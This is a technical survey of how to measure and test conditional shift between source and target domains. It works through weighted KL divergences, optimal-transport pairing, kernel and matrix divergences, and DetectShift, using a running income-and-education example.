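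Other compromises between source and target give other values. Webb, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Concept Drift*, weight inputs by the average of the two input marginals. For Target C, this gives 0.153 with KL and 0.12 with total variation, the measure they use. Cai and colleagues mention weights proportional to the smaller of p(x) and q(x), which give 0.085. They also mention keeping only inputs where the smaller density is at least ε times the larger. Among graduates in Target C, the smaller density is 0.2 times the larger, so the divergence is 0.153 if ε is just below 0.2 and drops to zero if ε is just above, because graduates are then excluded. In their experiments, Cai and colleagues found that the choice of shared distribution made little difference to the conclusions.

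### Why the average can be undefined

Suppose 20% of people in the target have a doctorate (x = 2), and 80% of those have a higher income. Nobody in the source has a doctorate. For every other x, p(y|x) is the same in the target as in the source. How large is the conditional shift?

The source's p(y=1|x=2) could be any number r, since p(2, y) is zero whatever r is. If r = 0.8, there is no conditional shift. If r = 0, the target-weighted total variation is 0.16 and the KL divergence is infinite. More source data would not determine r, because the source never produces a person with x = 2. A fitted model will output a probability at x = 2, but only by extrapolating.

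Chen and Xia prove this in general. A conditional probability only has to give the correct joint probability when averaged over any set of inputs with the source's weights. If the source gives a set Z probability zero, then Z adds nothing to these averages, so one can replace p(y|x) on Z with any constant c between 0 and 1. But if the target gives Z positive probability, the average of p(y|x) over the target's inputs includes c times that probability. Chen and Xia call this average arbitrary, but in their proof it varies only over an interval as wide as the target's probability of Z, so it may still be informative when that probability is small.

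Many papers avoid the problem by assumption. Tasche assumes that any event with zero probability in the source also has zero probability in the target, which target weights require. Chen and Xia (2025), in *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts*, an earlier version of their paper, define the average at matching inputs only when the two input marginals have the same support (roughly, the region where they place probability). Equal support is not quite enough. A source that gives every fraction between 0 and 1 some probability has the same support as a target spread evenly over the interval, yet the target has zero probability of producing a fraction.

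Domains can stop overlapping suddenly. In the Australian electricity data that Webb and colleagues study, the price and demand in Victoria are constant until May 1997, when trading between the states began, and vary afterwards. Later records can therefore have inputs that no earlier record has. Webb and colleagues average over the inputs of both periods, which gives weight to those inputs even though the earlier period's conditional is undefined there. They also sort each variable into five bins, which makes exact matches more common by treating different values as the same.

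Overlap also gets rarer as features are added. Suppose each feature is a coin flip that comes up heads with probability 0.5 in the source and 0.6 in the target, independently of the others. The probability the domains have in common, Σ min(p(x), q(x)), is 0.74 with ten features and 0.02 with 500. *Overlap in Observational Studies with High-Dimensional Covariates* (2017) shows that strict overlap, which requires the density ratio to stay between fixed positive limits, restricts the difference between two groups more tightly as the number of features grows. Strict overlap can fail even with a single feature. If that feature is Gaussian in both groups, the ratio stays within such limits only if the two distributions are identical.

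Adding features can remove conditional shift, as recording smoking did in the earlier medical example, but each added feature makes it harder to find the same x in both domains. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) describes a similar tradeoff in studies of treatments, where recording more about patients usually makes the groups more comparable in principle but makes overlap less plausible.

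### Pairing nearby inputs

*Decision-Focused Optimal Transport* (2026) notes that the Wasserstein distance remains informative when the domains do not overlap. Chen and Xia use the transport plan behind this distance to match source inputs with nearby target inputs, then compare the labels within each pair.

The matching γ is a joint distribution of a source input x and a target input x′, with P_X and Q_X as its marginals. Chen and Xia choose the γ* that minimizes

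E_γ[ d(x, x′) ] + β KL(γ ‖ P_X ⊗ Q_X)

Here d is a distance between inputs, P_X ⊗ Q_X pairs inputs at random, and β sets the penalty for departing from random pairing. This is entropic optimal transport, and with β = 0 it is the ordinary Wasserstein-1 problem. Their measure of conditional shift, called the paired shift below, is the average distance between the label distributions of paired inputs:

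paired shift = E_γ*[ W₁(P_Y|x, Q_Y|x′) ]

The paired shift uses the source's conditional only at inputs from the source, and the target's only at inputs from the target. Changing either conditional on a set of inputs that has probability zero in its own domain therefore leaves the paired shift unchanged, even if the domains share no inputs.

The penalty makes the matching unique. Without it, two plans can move cases the same average distance but pair different labels. Suppose the source's inputs are 0 and 1 and the target's are 1 and 2, all equally likely within their domain. The source's labels are 0 at x = 0 and 1 at x = 1, and the target's are 1 at x = 1 and 0 at x = 2. If every source case moves one step to the right, the average distance is 1 and every pair has unequal labels, so the paired shift is 1. If the source cases at x = 1 stay in place and those at x = 0 move two steps, the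 average distance is also 1, but every pair has equal labels, so the paired shift is 0. For any β above zero, the penalty makes the pairing random, and the paired shift is 0.5.

The optimal matching is unique. The transport cost is linear in γ and the KL penalty is strictly convex, so a mixture of two different optimal matchings would have a lower objective value than either, contradicting their optimality. The lemma and the theorem both require β to be positive.

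But the penalty can make the paired shift positive even when the domains are identical. If x is 0 or 1 with equal probability and y = x in both domains, a fraction 1/(1 + e^(1/β)) of the pairs have unequal inputs. The paired shift equals this fraction, which is 0.7% at β = 0.2 and 27% at β = 1. Chen and Xia recommend a small positive β. On ColoredMNIST, a benchmark of coloured handwritten digits, raising β from 0.001 to 0.2 changed their estimate only from 1.446 to 1.490.

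### Estimating the paired shift from noisy labels

To estimate the paired shift, Chen and Xia compute the optimal matching between the two samples of inputs. Each pair of records i and j gets a weight γ̂ᵢⱼ, and the estimate is the weighted average distance between their observed labels:

estimate = Σ γ̂ᵢⱼ d(yᵢ, yⱼ′), summed over source records i and target records j

This estimate is too high when labels are noisy. Two people with the same chance of a higher income can still have different incomes, and the estimator counts each such difference as shift. For binary labels that equal 1 with probabilities a and b, the Wasserstein distance is |a − b|, but two independent labels differ with probability a(1 − b) + b(1 − a), which is at least as large.

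In the running example, two large samples from the same source would give an estimate of 0.18, with β close to zero, although the true value is 0. For Target B, the estimate would be 0.34, although the true value is 0.20. Subtracting 0.18 as a baseline would overcorrect, giving 0.16, because the bias depends on the noise in both domains.

Chen and Xia prove that the estimator converges to the paired shift plus this bias, under conditions that include bounded labels and smooth conditionals. The bias is zero if x determines y. Otherwise it is at most the square root of the smallest squared error any predictor could achieve in one domain, plus the same quantity for the other domain. For Target B this limit is 0.71, five times the actual bias of 0.14. Chen and Xia also tested the bias on synthetic data with a true shift of 1. When the label noise had a standard deviation of 0.5, the estimate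 was 0.14 too high. At a standard deviation of 2, noise added 1.45, more than half of the estimated shift.

### What the paired shift measures

Even without noise, the paired shift does not isolate a change in p(y|x). Suppose y = x in both domains, every source input is 0, and every target input is 1. Any matching must then pair a source point labelled 0 with a target point labelled 1, so the paired shift is 1 even though the labelling rule is the same in both domains.

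The matching can also pair different inputs when the domains overlap. In Target A, only the share of graduates changes, so the matching has to pair 40% of people in the source, all non-graduates, with graduates in the target. Non-graduates have a 0.1 chance of a higher income and graduates have a 0.9 chance, so the paired shift is 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32. The table compares this with the average total variation between the conditionals at the same input, again with β close to zero. For binary labels, total variation and Wasserstein distance are the same.

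| | Target A | Target B | Target C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same-input shift, target weights | 0 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Same-input shift, source weights | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Paired shift | 0.32 | 0.20 | 0.36 |
| Error of the model y = x | 10% | 30% | 14% |

Target B has the largest error and the smallest paired shift. The paired shift combines how much p(y|x) differs between the domains with how much it varies between the inputs in a pair.

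A smoothness assumption can partly separate these. If one labelling rule holds in both domains and satisfies the Lipschitz condition with constant L, the paired shift cannot exceed L times the average distance between paired inputs. A larger value is evidence of conditional shift. In the degree example, L is 0.8. For Target A, the limit is 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32 and the paired shift equals it, so there is no evidence of conditional shift. For Target B, the paired inputs are identical, so the limit is 0 and any positive value is evidence of conditional shift. For Target C, the limit is again 0.32, and the paired shift exceeds it by 0.04.

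Chen and Xia applied the measure to a Kaggle contest in which entrants predicted the stability of enzymes from unseen families. They concluded that the predictions generalized badly because of a large conditional shift between families. The paired shift alone can't establish this, because the families may also differ in their inputs, and distance between paired inputs can raise the paired shift even when the rule relating inputs to outputs is unchanged.

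The paired shift is more useful for anticipating the errors of a smooth model. Such a model makes similar predictions at nearby inputs, so it will err at x′ if the labels there differ for any reason from those it learned at x. In the y = x test, a model trained only on the label 0 may well predict 0 everywhere and get every target case wrong. This is why the paired shift works as a term in Chen and Xia's bound on the target error. It also works for continuous inputs, where two samples may be close together without sharing any exact value.

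### Comparing only where the domains overlap

The alternative is to average only over inputs that occur in both domains and to report how much of the target that leaves out. In the doctorate example, there is no conditional shift among the 80% of the target that can be compared, and nothing is known about the other 20%. In the y = x test, the whole target is left out, so conditional shift cannot be measured. This is less convenient than reporting a single number, but it avoids attributing a difference between inputs to a change in p(y|x).

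With continuous inputs, the analyst has to define overlap. Any two Gaussian domains, for example, overlap completely in principle, because a Gaussian density is positive everywhere. Mishra and Liu (2025), in *ODD*, require the density to exceed a threshold in both domains. In practice they look for target records that a domain classifier mistakes for source records, or weight the records by the classifier's probabilities. They aim to bound a model's error from unlabelled target data and assume that the labelling rule is the same in both domains, so they use the overlap without measuring conditional shift in it. A density threshold depends on the input's units, because measuring in cents instead of dollars divides the density by 100. A threshold on the density ratio avoids this problem.

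Any cut-off can discard a lot of data. Li and colleagues cite a study in which restricting the classifier's probability to between 0.1 and 0.9 removed 90% of the sample. The shared distribution has no cut-off, but rescaling its weights to sum to 1 removes the information about how much the domains overlap. Reporting 2 Σ p(x)q(x)/(p(x) + q(x)) as well supplies that information. This quantity is 1 when the input marginals are identical, 0 when they are disjoint, and 0.81 for Target C.

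An analyst can also bound what happens outside the overlap. Khan, Saveski and Ugander (2023), in *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap*, do this for the related problem of estimating how well a new decision policy would perform using only data from an old one. They estimate the contribution of the overlap from the data and bound the rest, using either the range of possible outcomes or a Lipschitz condition with constant L on the average outcome. Under the Lipschitz condition, each observed point limits the average outcome at an unobserved point, and the limits widen with distance. On two partly synthetic examples, this condition gave tighter bounds than the range alone. L cannot be confirmed from the data outside the overlap, so Khan and colleagues suggest varying it to see how much the conclusion depends on it.

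The same method works for conditional shift. In the doctorate example, the target-weighted total variation lies between 0 and 0.16 without a smoothness assumption. Suppose a doctorate is one step above a degree and L is 0.8, the smallest value consistent with the source. Then the source probability of a higher income for someone with a doctorate lies between 0.1 and 1, and the total variation lies between 0 and 0.14. The range narrows only slightly because income depends steeply on education in this example. In the y = x test with L = 1, the conditional shift could be anything from 0 to 1, and the paired shift is at the top of that range.

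## Kernel and matrix measures of conditional shift

The conditional KL divergence is hard to compute from data because it requires the density of y at each x in both domains, or the ratio of the two densities, and a sample gives neither directly. A common workaround is to use the chain-rule subtraction and estimate both divergences from the distances between records and their nearest neighbours. Yu and colleagues note that the result can be negative, and that it is not differentiable, so it can't be used as a term in a neural network's loss.

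KL can also be infinite, for example if no non-graduate in the source had a higher income but 10% of those in the target did. Yin, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Domain Adaptation with Cauchy-Schwarz Divergence*, partly blame this for the instability they saw when training networks with a KL penalty.

The main alternatives compare records through kernels or summarize each domain by a covariance matrix. They are easier to compute, but some respond to things other than a change in p(y|x).

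### Conditional MMD as a distance between operators

A kernel on labels, l(y, y′), is the inner product of two feature vectors, φ(y) and φ(y′). The mean embedding of a distribution is its average feature vector, and the MMD between two distributions is the distance between their mean embeddings. A conditional distribution has a separate mean embedding for each input x, μ(x) = E[φ(y)|x].

*Conditional Generative Moment-Matching Networks* (Ren, Zhu and colleagues, 2016) uses one linear operator C to describe all these embeddings. C maps an input's feature vector to the mean embedding of the labels at that input. Its formula is that of a regression coefficient, the covariance between labels and inputs divided by the variance of the inputs, with feature vectors in place of the raw values. The paper's conditional MMD is the squared distance between the two domains' operators, ‖C_P − C_Q‖².

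To estimate it, let K_P and L_P be the tables of similarities among the source inputs and among the source labels, and let K_Q and L_Q be the same for the target. K_PQ compares source inputs with target inputs, and L_QP compares target labels with source labels. With R_P = (K_P + λI)⁻¹ and R_Q = (K_Q + λI)⁻¹, the estimate is

tr(K_P R_P L_P R_P) + tr(K_Q R_Q L_Q R_Q) − 2 tr(K_PQ R_Q L_QP R_P)

where tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. The small number λ keeps the inversion stable. Inverting a matrix takes time proportional to the cube of the number of records, so doubling the sample multiplies the work by eight. Inversion was also a practical obstacle for Yin and colleagues, whose attempt to train a network with this measure failed because the inverse was numerically unstable.

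The choice of λ can also make the estimated shift larger than zero when p(y|x) has not changed. Suppose we draw 100 records from the source and 100 from Target A, with labels in exactly the expected proportions, and use the crude kernel that scores 1 for identical values and 0 otherwise. The estimated embedding at x is then the true one times n/(n + λ), where n is the number of records with that x. The source sample has 50 non-graduates and the target sample has 10, so λ shrinks the target embedding more. The estimated shift is 0.095 with λ = 10 and 0.004 with λ = 1. Yu and colleagues found λ hard to tune and blamed it for the measure's poor results in clustering time series.

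The operator also has to exist, and Ren and colleagues need a smoothness assumption to guarantee this. *Measuring Differences between Conditional Distributions using Kernel Embeddings* (2026) explains that the conditional must be smooth enough relative to the input marginal and the kernel. Park and Muandet (2020), in *A Measure-Theoretic Approach to Kernel Conditional Mean Embeddings*, consider such assumptions too stringent and do without the operator. They treat μ(x) as a function of x that can be estimated by regressing φ(y) on x. The distance between the two domains' embeddings, called the maximum conditional mean discrepancy, is then also a function of x. *A continuous Structural Intervention Distance to compare Causal Graphs* (2023) uses this version because it needs fewer assumptions.

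"Conditional MMD" can therefore mean several things. *Measuring Differences between Conditional Distributions using Kernel Embeddings* applies the name to every kernel measure of difference between conditionals and uses subscripts to tell them apart. Whether a conditional MMD is faithful depends on which of these measures it is.

### The expected conditional MMD

The expected conditional MMD averages the squared MMD at each input:

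Σ w(x) MMD²(P_Y|x, Q_Y|x)

This average has the same form as the weighted divergences in the previous section, so the choice of w matters in the same way. If the label kernel is characteristic, meaning that its MMD is faithful, the average is zero exactly when the conditionals agree at every input that w can produce. For binary labels and the crude kernel, the squared MMD at x is 2(b(x) − a(x))², where a(x) and b(x) are the source and target probabilities that y = 1. With target weights, the measure is therefore twice the Brier regret, or 0.16 for Target B.

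Chattejee, Niu and Bhattacharya (2024), in *A Kernel-Based Conditional Two-Sample Test Using Nearest Neighbors*, estimate it from data in which every input comes with two labels, y from one conditional and u from the other. For two records i and j, they compute

H(i, j) = l(yᵢ, yⱼ) + l(uᵢ, uⱼ) − l(yᵢ, uⱼ) − l(yⱼ, uᵢ)

The estimator averages H over each record's K nearest neighbours and then over all records. With n records, this takes time proportional to Kn log n, far less than inverting a matrix would take.

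Neighbours rarely have exactly the same x, but this doesn't create a false shift. If the two conditionals are equal, all four terms of H(i, j) have the same average, even when records i and j have different inputs, so H averages to zero. Chen and Xia's paired shift doesn't have this property.

The same property leads to a simple test. Chatterjee and colleagues multiply the estimate by √(nK) and divide by an estimate of its standard deviation. If the conditionals are equal, the result approaches a standard normal distribution, so a test at the 5% level rejects equality when the result is above 1.96 or below −1.96. The ordinary MMD test usually requires reshuffling the data many times to find its threshold. The theorem that gives the normal limit requires K to grow more slowly than n^(1/44), which is about 1.4 for a million records, so in practice K has to be a small constant.

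The design needs two labels at each input, which seriously limits its use for comparing deployments. A person in South Dakota has one income, and nobody observes what that person would have earned in California. The design suits comparisons where a computer can generate one of the labels. Chatterjee and colleagues use it to check whether an image classifier's predicted probabilities are accurate, by drawing a label from each predicted distribution and comparing it with the true label. The test detected miscalibration in a network trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs.

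The same approach can compare a source model with labelled target data. For each target input, one draws a label from the model's prediction and pairs it with the observed label. Because the model can supply as many labels as needed, Chatterjee and colleagues can also replace the normal approximation with repeated draws, which keeps the false alarm rate at or below the chosen level for any sample size. But this tests whether the target follows the fitted model, so if the model fits the source badly, the test can reject even when p(y|x) is the same in both domains. Unpaired samples are the usual case, and most tests for them need an estimate of the input densities or their ratio.

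### Matrix divergences

*Measuring the Discrepancy between Conditional Distributions* (2020) compares matrices that summarize the two domains. The simplest choice is the covariance matrix, which holds the variance of each variable and the covariance of each pair. The von Neumann divergence between two such matrices S and T is

D(S, T) = tr(S ln S − S ln T − S + T)

where ln is the matrix logarithm. It is one of the Bregman matrix divergences. Each of these starts from a strictly convex function F and measures how far F(S) lies above the tangent to F at T. The von Neumann divergence uses F(S) = tr(S ln S − S).

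The conditional version copies the KL chain rule. It subtracts the divergence for the inputs alone from the divergence for inputs and labels together:

D(S_xy, T_xy) − D(S_x, T_x)

With N records and d variables, this takes time proportional to Nd² + d³. There is no kernel width or λ to choose, and the result is differentiable.

This measure can miss a conditional shift. If everyone's income rose by the same amount, p(y|x) would change at every x, but the covariance matrix would not change. The measure would be zero, so it is not faithful.

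The conditional von Neumann divergence can also be positive when there is no conditional shift, because von Neumann divergence doesn't have a chain rule like the one for KL divergence. A standard inequality for relative entropy implies that the conditional divergence is at least the von Neumann divergence between the two variances of y. In Target A, the variance of y falls from 0.25 to 0.148 only because there are more graduates, and the conditional divergence is 0.036.

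Another member of the family, the LogDet divergence, avoids this error in Target A:

D(S, T) = tr(T⁻¹S) − ln(|S|/|T|) − d

where |S| is the determinant. This is twice the KL divergence between two Gaussians with equal means and covariance matrices S and T, so the chain rule holds exactly, and Target A gets zero. LogDet still effectively compares two straight-line fits, though. If y depends on x along a curve, the best line depends on which inputs are common, and a covariate shift can again produce a positive value. LogDet also misses a constant shift in y. To capture more than variances and covariances, *Measuring the Discrepancy between Conditional Distributions* replaces the covariance matrix with a correntropy matrix, whose entries are average kernel similarities between pairs of variables.

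### The conditional Cauchy-Schwarz divergence

Yu and colleagues base their measure on the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, by which the squared inner product of two functions is at most the product of their squared lengths. They apply it to the two conditionals as functions of x and y:

CS = ln Σ p(y|x)² + ln Σ q(y|x)² − 2 ln Σ p(y|x) q(y|x), each summed over all x and y

This measure is never negative, by the inequality. It is zero only if one conditional is a constant multiple of the other, and the constant must be 1 because both conditionals sum to 1 over the labels. The measure is therefore faithful as long as the sums are finite.

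For the source, each value of x contributes 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82 to the first sum, which comes to 1.64. For Target B, non-graduates contribute 0.82 and graduates 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5, so the second sum is 1.32. The third sum is also 1.32, and the divergence is ln(1.64/1.32) = 0.217. Target C has the same p(y|x) as Target B, so its divergence is the same, although it has far fewer graduates.

The table gives the exact values for all these measures. The two MMD rows use the crude kernel and squared distances.

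| | Target A | Target B | Target C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional KL, target weights | 0 | 0.255 | 0.051 |
| Conditional MMD between operators | 0 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Expected conditional MMD, target weights | 0 | 0.16 | 0.032 |
| Conditional von Neumann | 0.036 | 0.064 | 0.083 |
| Conditional Cauchy-Schwarz | 0 | 0.217 | 0.217 |

Only the two measures with target weights reflect how few people the change affects in Target C. The Cauchy-Schwarz divergence has the same weakness as equal weights, because splitting non-graduates into three groups would lower its value for Target B from 0.217 to 0.103.

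The Cauchy-Schwarz divergence stays finite in many cases where the KL divergence is infinite. In the opening example, where no non-graduate in the source had a higher income, the Cauchy-Schwarz divergence would be only 0.009 if graduates were unchanged. It becomes infinite when the two conditionals have no label in common at any input, as with the completely swapped labels.

To estimate the divergence, Yu and colleagues replace the densities with kernel averages. Let n_P(x) be the sum of the kernel similarities between x and all the source inputs, roughly the number of source records near x. Let p̂(y|x) be the average similarity between y and the source labels, weighted by how close their inputs are to x. Define n_Q and q̂ in the same way from the target records. The estimate is

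ln Σ p̂(yⱼ|xⱼ)/n_P(xⱼ), summed over source records

+ ln Σ q̂(yⱼ|xⱼ)/n_Q(xⱼ), summed over target records

− ln Σ q̂(yⱼ|xⱼ)/n_P(xⱼ), summed over source records

− ln Σ p̂(yⱼ|xⱼ)/n_Q(xⱼ), summed over target records

The last two lines estimate the same quantity, once from each sample, which makes the result symmetric. The estimator requires a kernel width but no λ or matrix inversion. Its computation grows in proportion to the number of variables times the square of the number of records.

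Dividing by n_P or n_Q removes the input marginal, because many records at a common x then count no more than a few at a rare one. A single isolated record can therefore count as much as a cluster of fifty with nearly identical inputs. If the isolated record is in a region where the other domain has almost no data, its cross term depends on whichever records from that domain happen to be closest. The estimator still returns a number there, although the data contain almost no information about the other domain's conditional distribution.

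### Why the range of inputs matters

With continuous inputs the sums over x become integrals, which are usually infinite on an unbounded input space. Suppose y is normally distributed with variance 1 around some function of x. The integral of p(y|x)² over y is then 0.282 at every x, so integrating over all real x gives infinity. The other two terms are also infinite, so the divergence is infinity minus infinity, which is undefined.

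Restricting x to a bounded range makes the divergence finite, but it then depends on the range. Suppose the target's average label is 3 higher than the source's on an interval of length 1, and the two conditionals agree everywhere else. The divergence is 0.187 if x covers a range of length 10 and 0.018 if it covers a range of length 100. As the range grows, the divergence goes to zero even though the shift is still there.

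This problem is easy to miss because the estimate is finite for any sample. The sample effectively determines the range of integration, so a larger sample, which reaches further into the tails, can give a different value for the same two domains. For continuous inputs, one remedy is to fix a bounded range in advance and compare only values computed over that range. Another is to put a weighting distribution w(x) inside all three integrals, which keeps them finite if the label densities are bounded, but then the user again has to choose the weights.

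### How well the measures tell conditionals apart

Yu and colleagues tested four measures on five synthetic datasets with the same Gaussian input marginal and ten input features. In sets (a) and (b), y is the sum of the features plus standard normal noise and a constant, which is 1 in (a) and 4 in (b). Set (c) is like (a) but with noise from a logistic distribution with a higher mean and larger variance. Sets (d) and (e) are like (a) and (c), respectively, but sum the squared features.

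For each pair of sets, they drew 500 records from each set and computed the divergence. They then pooled the records, split them at random 500 times, and declared a difference if the original divergence was among the top 5%. The table shows how often they found a difference in 100 repetitions.

| Sets compared | Cauchy-Schwarz | KL | von Neumann | MMD between operators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) and (b): constant differs | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0 |
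| (a) and (c): noise differs | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0 |
| (d) and (e): noise differs, squared features | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.11 | 0 |
| A set and itself | 0.05–0.10 | 0.03–0.06 | 0.03–0.09 | 0.02–0.10 |

The covariance-based measure missed the difference between (a) and (b) because adding 3 to every label leaves the covariance matrix unchanged. It also did badly on (d) and (e). If the features are standard normal, a feature and its square are uncorrelated, so the measure counts all the variation from the squares as noise. The variance of y rises only from 21 to about 23, which is hard to detect with 500 records. In (a) and (c), by contrast, the features account for most of the variance, and the noise variance rises from 1 to 3.3.

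The Cauchy-Schwarz divergence had an advantage over KL only on sets (d) and (e). It also gave its most false alarms on these sets, 8% and 10% against 3% and 4% for KL, so its greater sensitivity may explain part of the gain. Its advantage was larger in a later experiment, in which Yin and colleagues used binary labels and 200 records per set, and changed only the threshold above which the label is 1. The Cauchy-Schwarz divergence detected the change in 72% of trials, compared with 25% for KL and at most 1% for the MMD between operators.

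A test that ignored the data would reject about 5% of the time, so a rate of exactly zero is strange. Yu and colleagues blame the permutation test, which they consider unreliable for this statistic, rather than the measure itself. A possible reason is that the random splits mix two conditionals, which makes the labels at a given input more variable and the estimated operators noisier. The divergence between two random halves could then exceed the divergence between the original sets. Random splitting also mixes the inputs, so this kind of test is suitable only when the two input marginals are equal, as they are here.

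In a second simulation by Yu and colleagues, the covariance-based von Neumann measure was the most accurate with Gaussian inputs but not with uniform ones. They generated 15 linear regression tasks whose coefficients formed a circle, and used each measure to identify neighbouring tasks. With Gaussian inputs, von Neumann got 6% of the links wrong, while the other three measures got 20% to 23% wrong. With uniform inputs, the error rates were 29% for both von Neumann and KL, 19% for Cauchy-Schwarz, and 42% for the MMD between operators.

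### Conditional alignment as a training penalty

Most of these measures come from research on domain adaptation, which tries to train a model for a target domain where labels are missing. A network turns each input x into features z, and a classifier predicts the label y from z. Many methods train the network to produce features with the same distribution in the source and target domains, but p(y|z) can still differ between them. This can happen even if p(y|x) is the same in both, because z may leave out information that matters for the label.

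Yu and colleagues therefore add two penalties to the usual classification loss on the source:

loss = source loss + α [ CS(Q_Z, P_Z) + CS(Q_ŷ|z, P_y|z) ]

The first penalty compares the features, the second compares the conditionals, and α sets their strength. The true target labels are unavailable, so the second penalty uses the classifier's predictions ŷ instead. Yin and colleagues use predictions in both domains.

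These substitutions prevent the penalty from measuring the conditional shift. If one classifier supplies the predictions in both domains, ŷ depends on z in the same way in both, and the exact divergence is zero whatever the true labels are. An estimate of it can still be positive, because the kernel compares records with slightly different features. If the source labels are real and the target labels are predicted, the penalty measures how far the classifier is from the source's p(y|z). Neither version can detect the shift in Target B, because its inputs have the same distribution as the source's, and without labels its data look the same as more source data.

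The penalties can still improve accuracy. In three tests that transferred a classifier of brain recordings to new data, Yu and colleagues raised its accuracy from 61% to 63%, from 72% to 80% and from 52% to 58%. On VisDA17, a large image benchmark, Yin and colleagues got 52% with a KL penalty on the features alone and 64% after adding the conditional penalty. The 52% is lower than originally reported, possibly because Yin and colleagues used smaller training batches. These gains show that the penalties help networks learn more useful features for these tasks, which they can do without accurately measuring the change in p(y|z).

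Shaker, Yu and Oñoro-Rubio (2021), in *Learning to Transfer with von Neumann Conditional Divergence*, apply the matrix measure to true and predicted labels at the same inputs. The input part is then zero, so a change in the input marginal can't distort the result. They trained models to predict product ratings from Amazon reviews in some categories and tested them in another. Their method had the lowest error in all seven categories, by 0.004 to 0.026 of a rating point. A predictor that was always one point too high would have zero loss under this measure, because the covariances would be correct. Shaker and colleagues mention that squared-error loss can replace the measure on the source tasks, which would remove this problem.

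A more common approach aligns p(z|y) instead of p(y|z), because there are usually only a few classes and a separate MMD can be computed for each. This also needs target labels, which *Decision Boundary Optimization-Informed Domain Adaptation* (Luo, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gets from a base classifier, such as one that copies the label of the nearest labelled record.

Guessed target labels can misrepresent the shift. In the source, 10% of people with lower incomes are graduates, and in Target B 36% are. But if the rule y = x supplies the target labels, every graduate is labelled as having a higher income (y = 1), so the Target B figure appears to be 0%. An alignment method would then try to correct for a fall in the share of graduates among people with lower incomes, when that share has actually risen.

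Even with the true labels, matching p(z|y) would not be enough to match p(y|z), which also depends on how common each class is. Yin and colleagues point out that aligning both p(z) and p(z|y) assumes that p(y) is the same in both domains. If the classes are distinguishable and their frequencies differ, the two alignments cannot both hold, because mixing the same class distributions in different proportions gives different distributions of z.

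## Estimating and testing conditional shift from labelled samples

The training penalties had to use guessed labels for the target domain. With labelled records from both domains, an analyst can estimate the conditional KL divergence and test whether it is zero. Maia Polo and colleagues do both with DetectShift, mostly by training ordinary classifiers.

### Estimating the two KL terms with classifiers

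DetectShift pools the records from both domains and splits the pool into a training set and a test set. It trains one classifier to predict a record's domain from (x, y), and another to predict it from x alone. Let c(x, y) be the probability, according to the first classifier, that a record comes from the target. If the training set has n_P source records and n_Q target records, the classifier's odds give an estimate of the density ratio:

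q(x, y)/p(x, y) ≈ (n_P/n_Q) × c(x, y)/(1 − c(x, y))

The average log of this ratio over the target records in the test set estimates the joint KL divergence. The same calculation with the classifier that uses only x estimates the input part. By the chain rule, subtracting the second estimate from the first gives an estimate of the conditional part.

In Target B, an ideal classifier trained on equal numbers of records gives odds of 5 for graduates with lower incomes, 0.556 for graduates with higher incomes, and 1 for everyone else. The average log odds in the target is 0.25 ln 5 + 0.25 ln 0.556 = 0.255. The classifier that uses only x gives odds of 1 for everyone, so the input part is 0 and the conditional part is 0.255, as before.

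If labelled target records are scarce but unlabelled ones are plentiful, Maia Polo and colleagues suggest training the x-only classifier first, then giving the other classifier its output instead of the full x. This makes training easier but can hide conditional shift. In Target B the x-only classifier outputs one half for everyone, so the other classifier can use only y, and the estimate falls from 0.255 to 0.082.

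### Why subtraction is fragile

In one of the paper's simulations, the inputs are Gaussian with variance 1, and their mean is 0 in the source and λ in the target. Given an input x, the label is Gaussian with variance 1, and its mean is x in the source and x + θ in the target. The input part of the KL divergence is λ²/2 and the conditional part is θ²/2.

With λ = 1 and θ = 0.2, the input part is 0.5, the conditional part is 0.02 and the joint divergence is 0.52. A 5% error in the joint estimate is 0.026, which is larger than the conditional part. If the joint estimate is 5% too low and the input estimate is exact, the estimated conditional part is negative.

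With 2,500 target records in the test set, the joint average has a standard error of about 0.02. DetectShift computes both averages on the same records, so most of this noise cancels in their difference. If the density ratios were exact, the standard error of the difference would be 0.004. Errors in the classifiers may not cancel, because the two classifiers are different models. The estimate is therefore least reliable when a small conditional shift accompanies a large covariate shift.

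### The conditional randomization test

To test for conditional shift, DetectShift fits a model of p(y|x) to the training records from both domains, which is legitimate if they share the same p(y|x). It then replaces the label of each target record in the test set with a random draw from this model and recomputes the estimated divergence. After B such redraws, the p-value is

(1 + number of redraws with an estimate at least as large as the real one) / (B + 1)

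The inputs stay the same in every redraw, so the estimated input part also stays the same and doesn't affect the comparison. An error in this estimate can therefore distort the reported size of the shift without changing the p-value.

The test depends on the model of p(y|x). Maia Polo and colleagues prove that the false-alarm rate is at most the chosen level α plus the total variation distance between two distributions of the whole set of test labels, one from the fitted model and one from the true p(y|x). This distance can be large even when the model is nearly right. If the true probability of a positive label is 0.50 for every record and the model's estimate is 0.52, the distance is about 0.16 for 100 test records and 0.47 for 1,000. The bound is a worst case, but keeping it low on a larger test set requires a more accurate model.

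DetectShift's test for a change in p(x|y) avoids this problem when y is discrete. It shuffles the domain labels among records with the same y, which keeps the false-alarm rate at or below α without requiring a model. An equivalent test for p(y|x) would need many records with exactly the same x.

### What DetectShift found

The Gaussian simulation used training and test sets of 2,500 records. When there was no conditional shift, the conditional test rejected in about 5% of runs, whatever the covariate shift. Its power, the probability of detecting a real shift, approached 1 as θ grew. This was a favourable case, because logistic regression can represent the true density ratios exactly and linear regression can represent the true p(y|x).

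Maia Polo and colleagues then compared DetectShift with other methods on sets of 500 records, and it had much higher power against conditional shift. The other methods included Webb and colleagues' binned total variation measure and tests that used classification accuracy in place of KL. Every test that needed p(y|x) used the true distribution, so the comparison did not measure how often a badly fitted model causes false alarms. The accuracy-based tests also used a more flexible classifier than DetectShift's logistic regression, which may explain part of the gap.

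The longest real series covers credit records from Brazil between August 2019 and May 2020. The label is whether a person will be 30 days late on a debt payment within the next three months. The analysis used 20,000 records a month and five features. The joint divergence from the first month and its input part both grew steadily. From February 2020, when the labels began to cover the pandemic, the gap between them widened, so p(y|x) accounted for a larger share of the shift. Maia Polo and colleagues suspect that relief measures by banks, such as longer payment periods, caused this.

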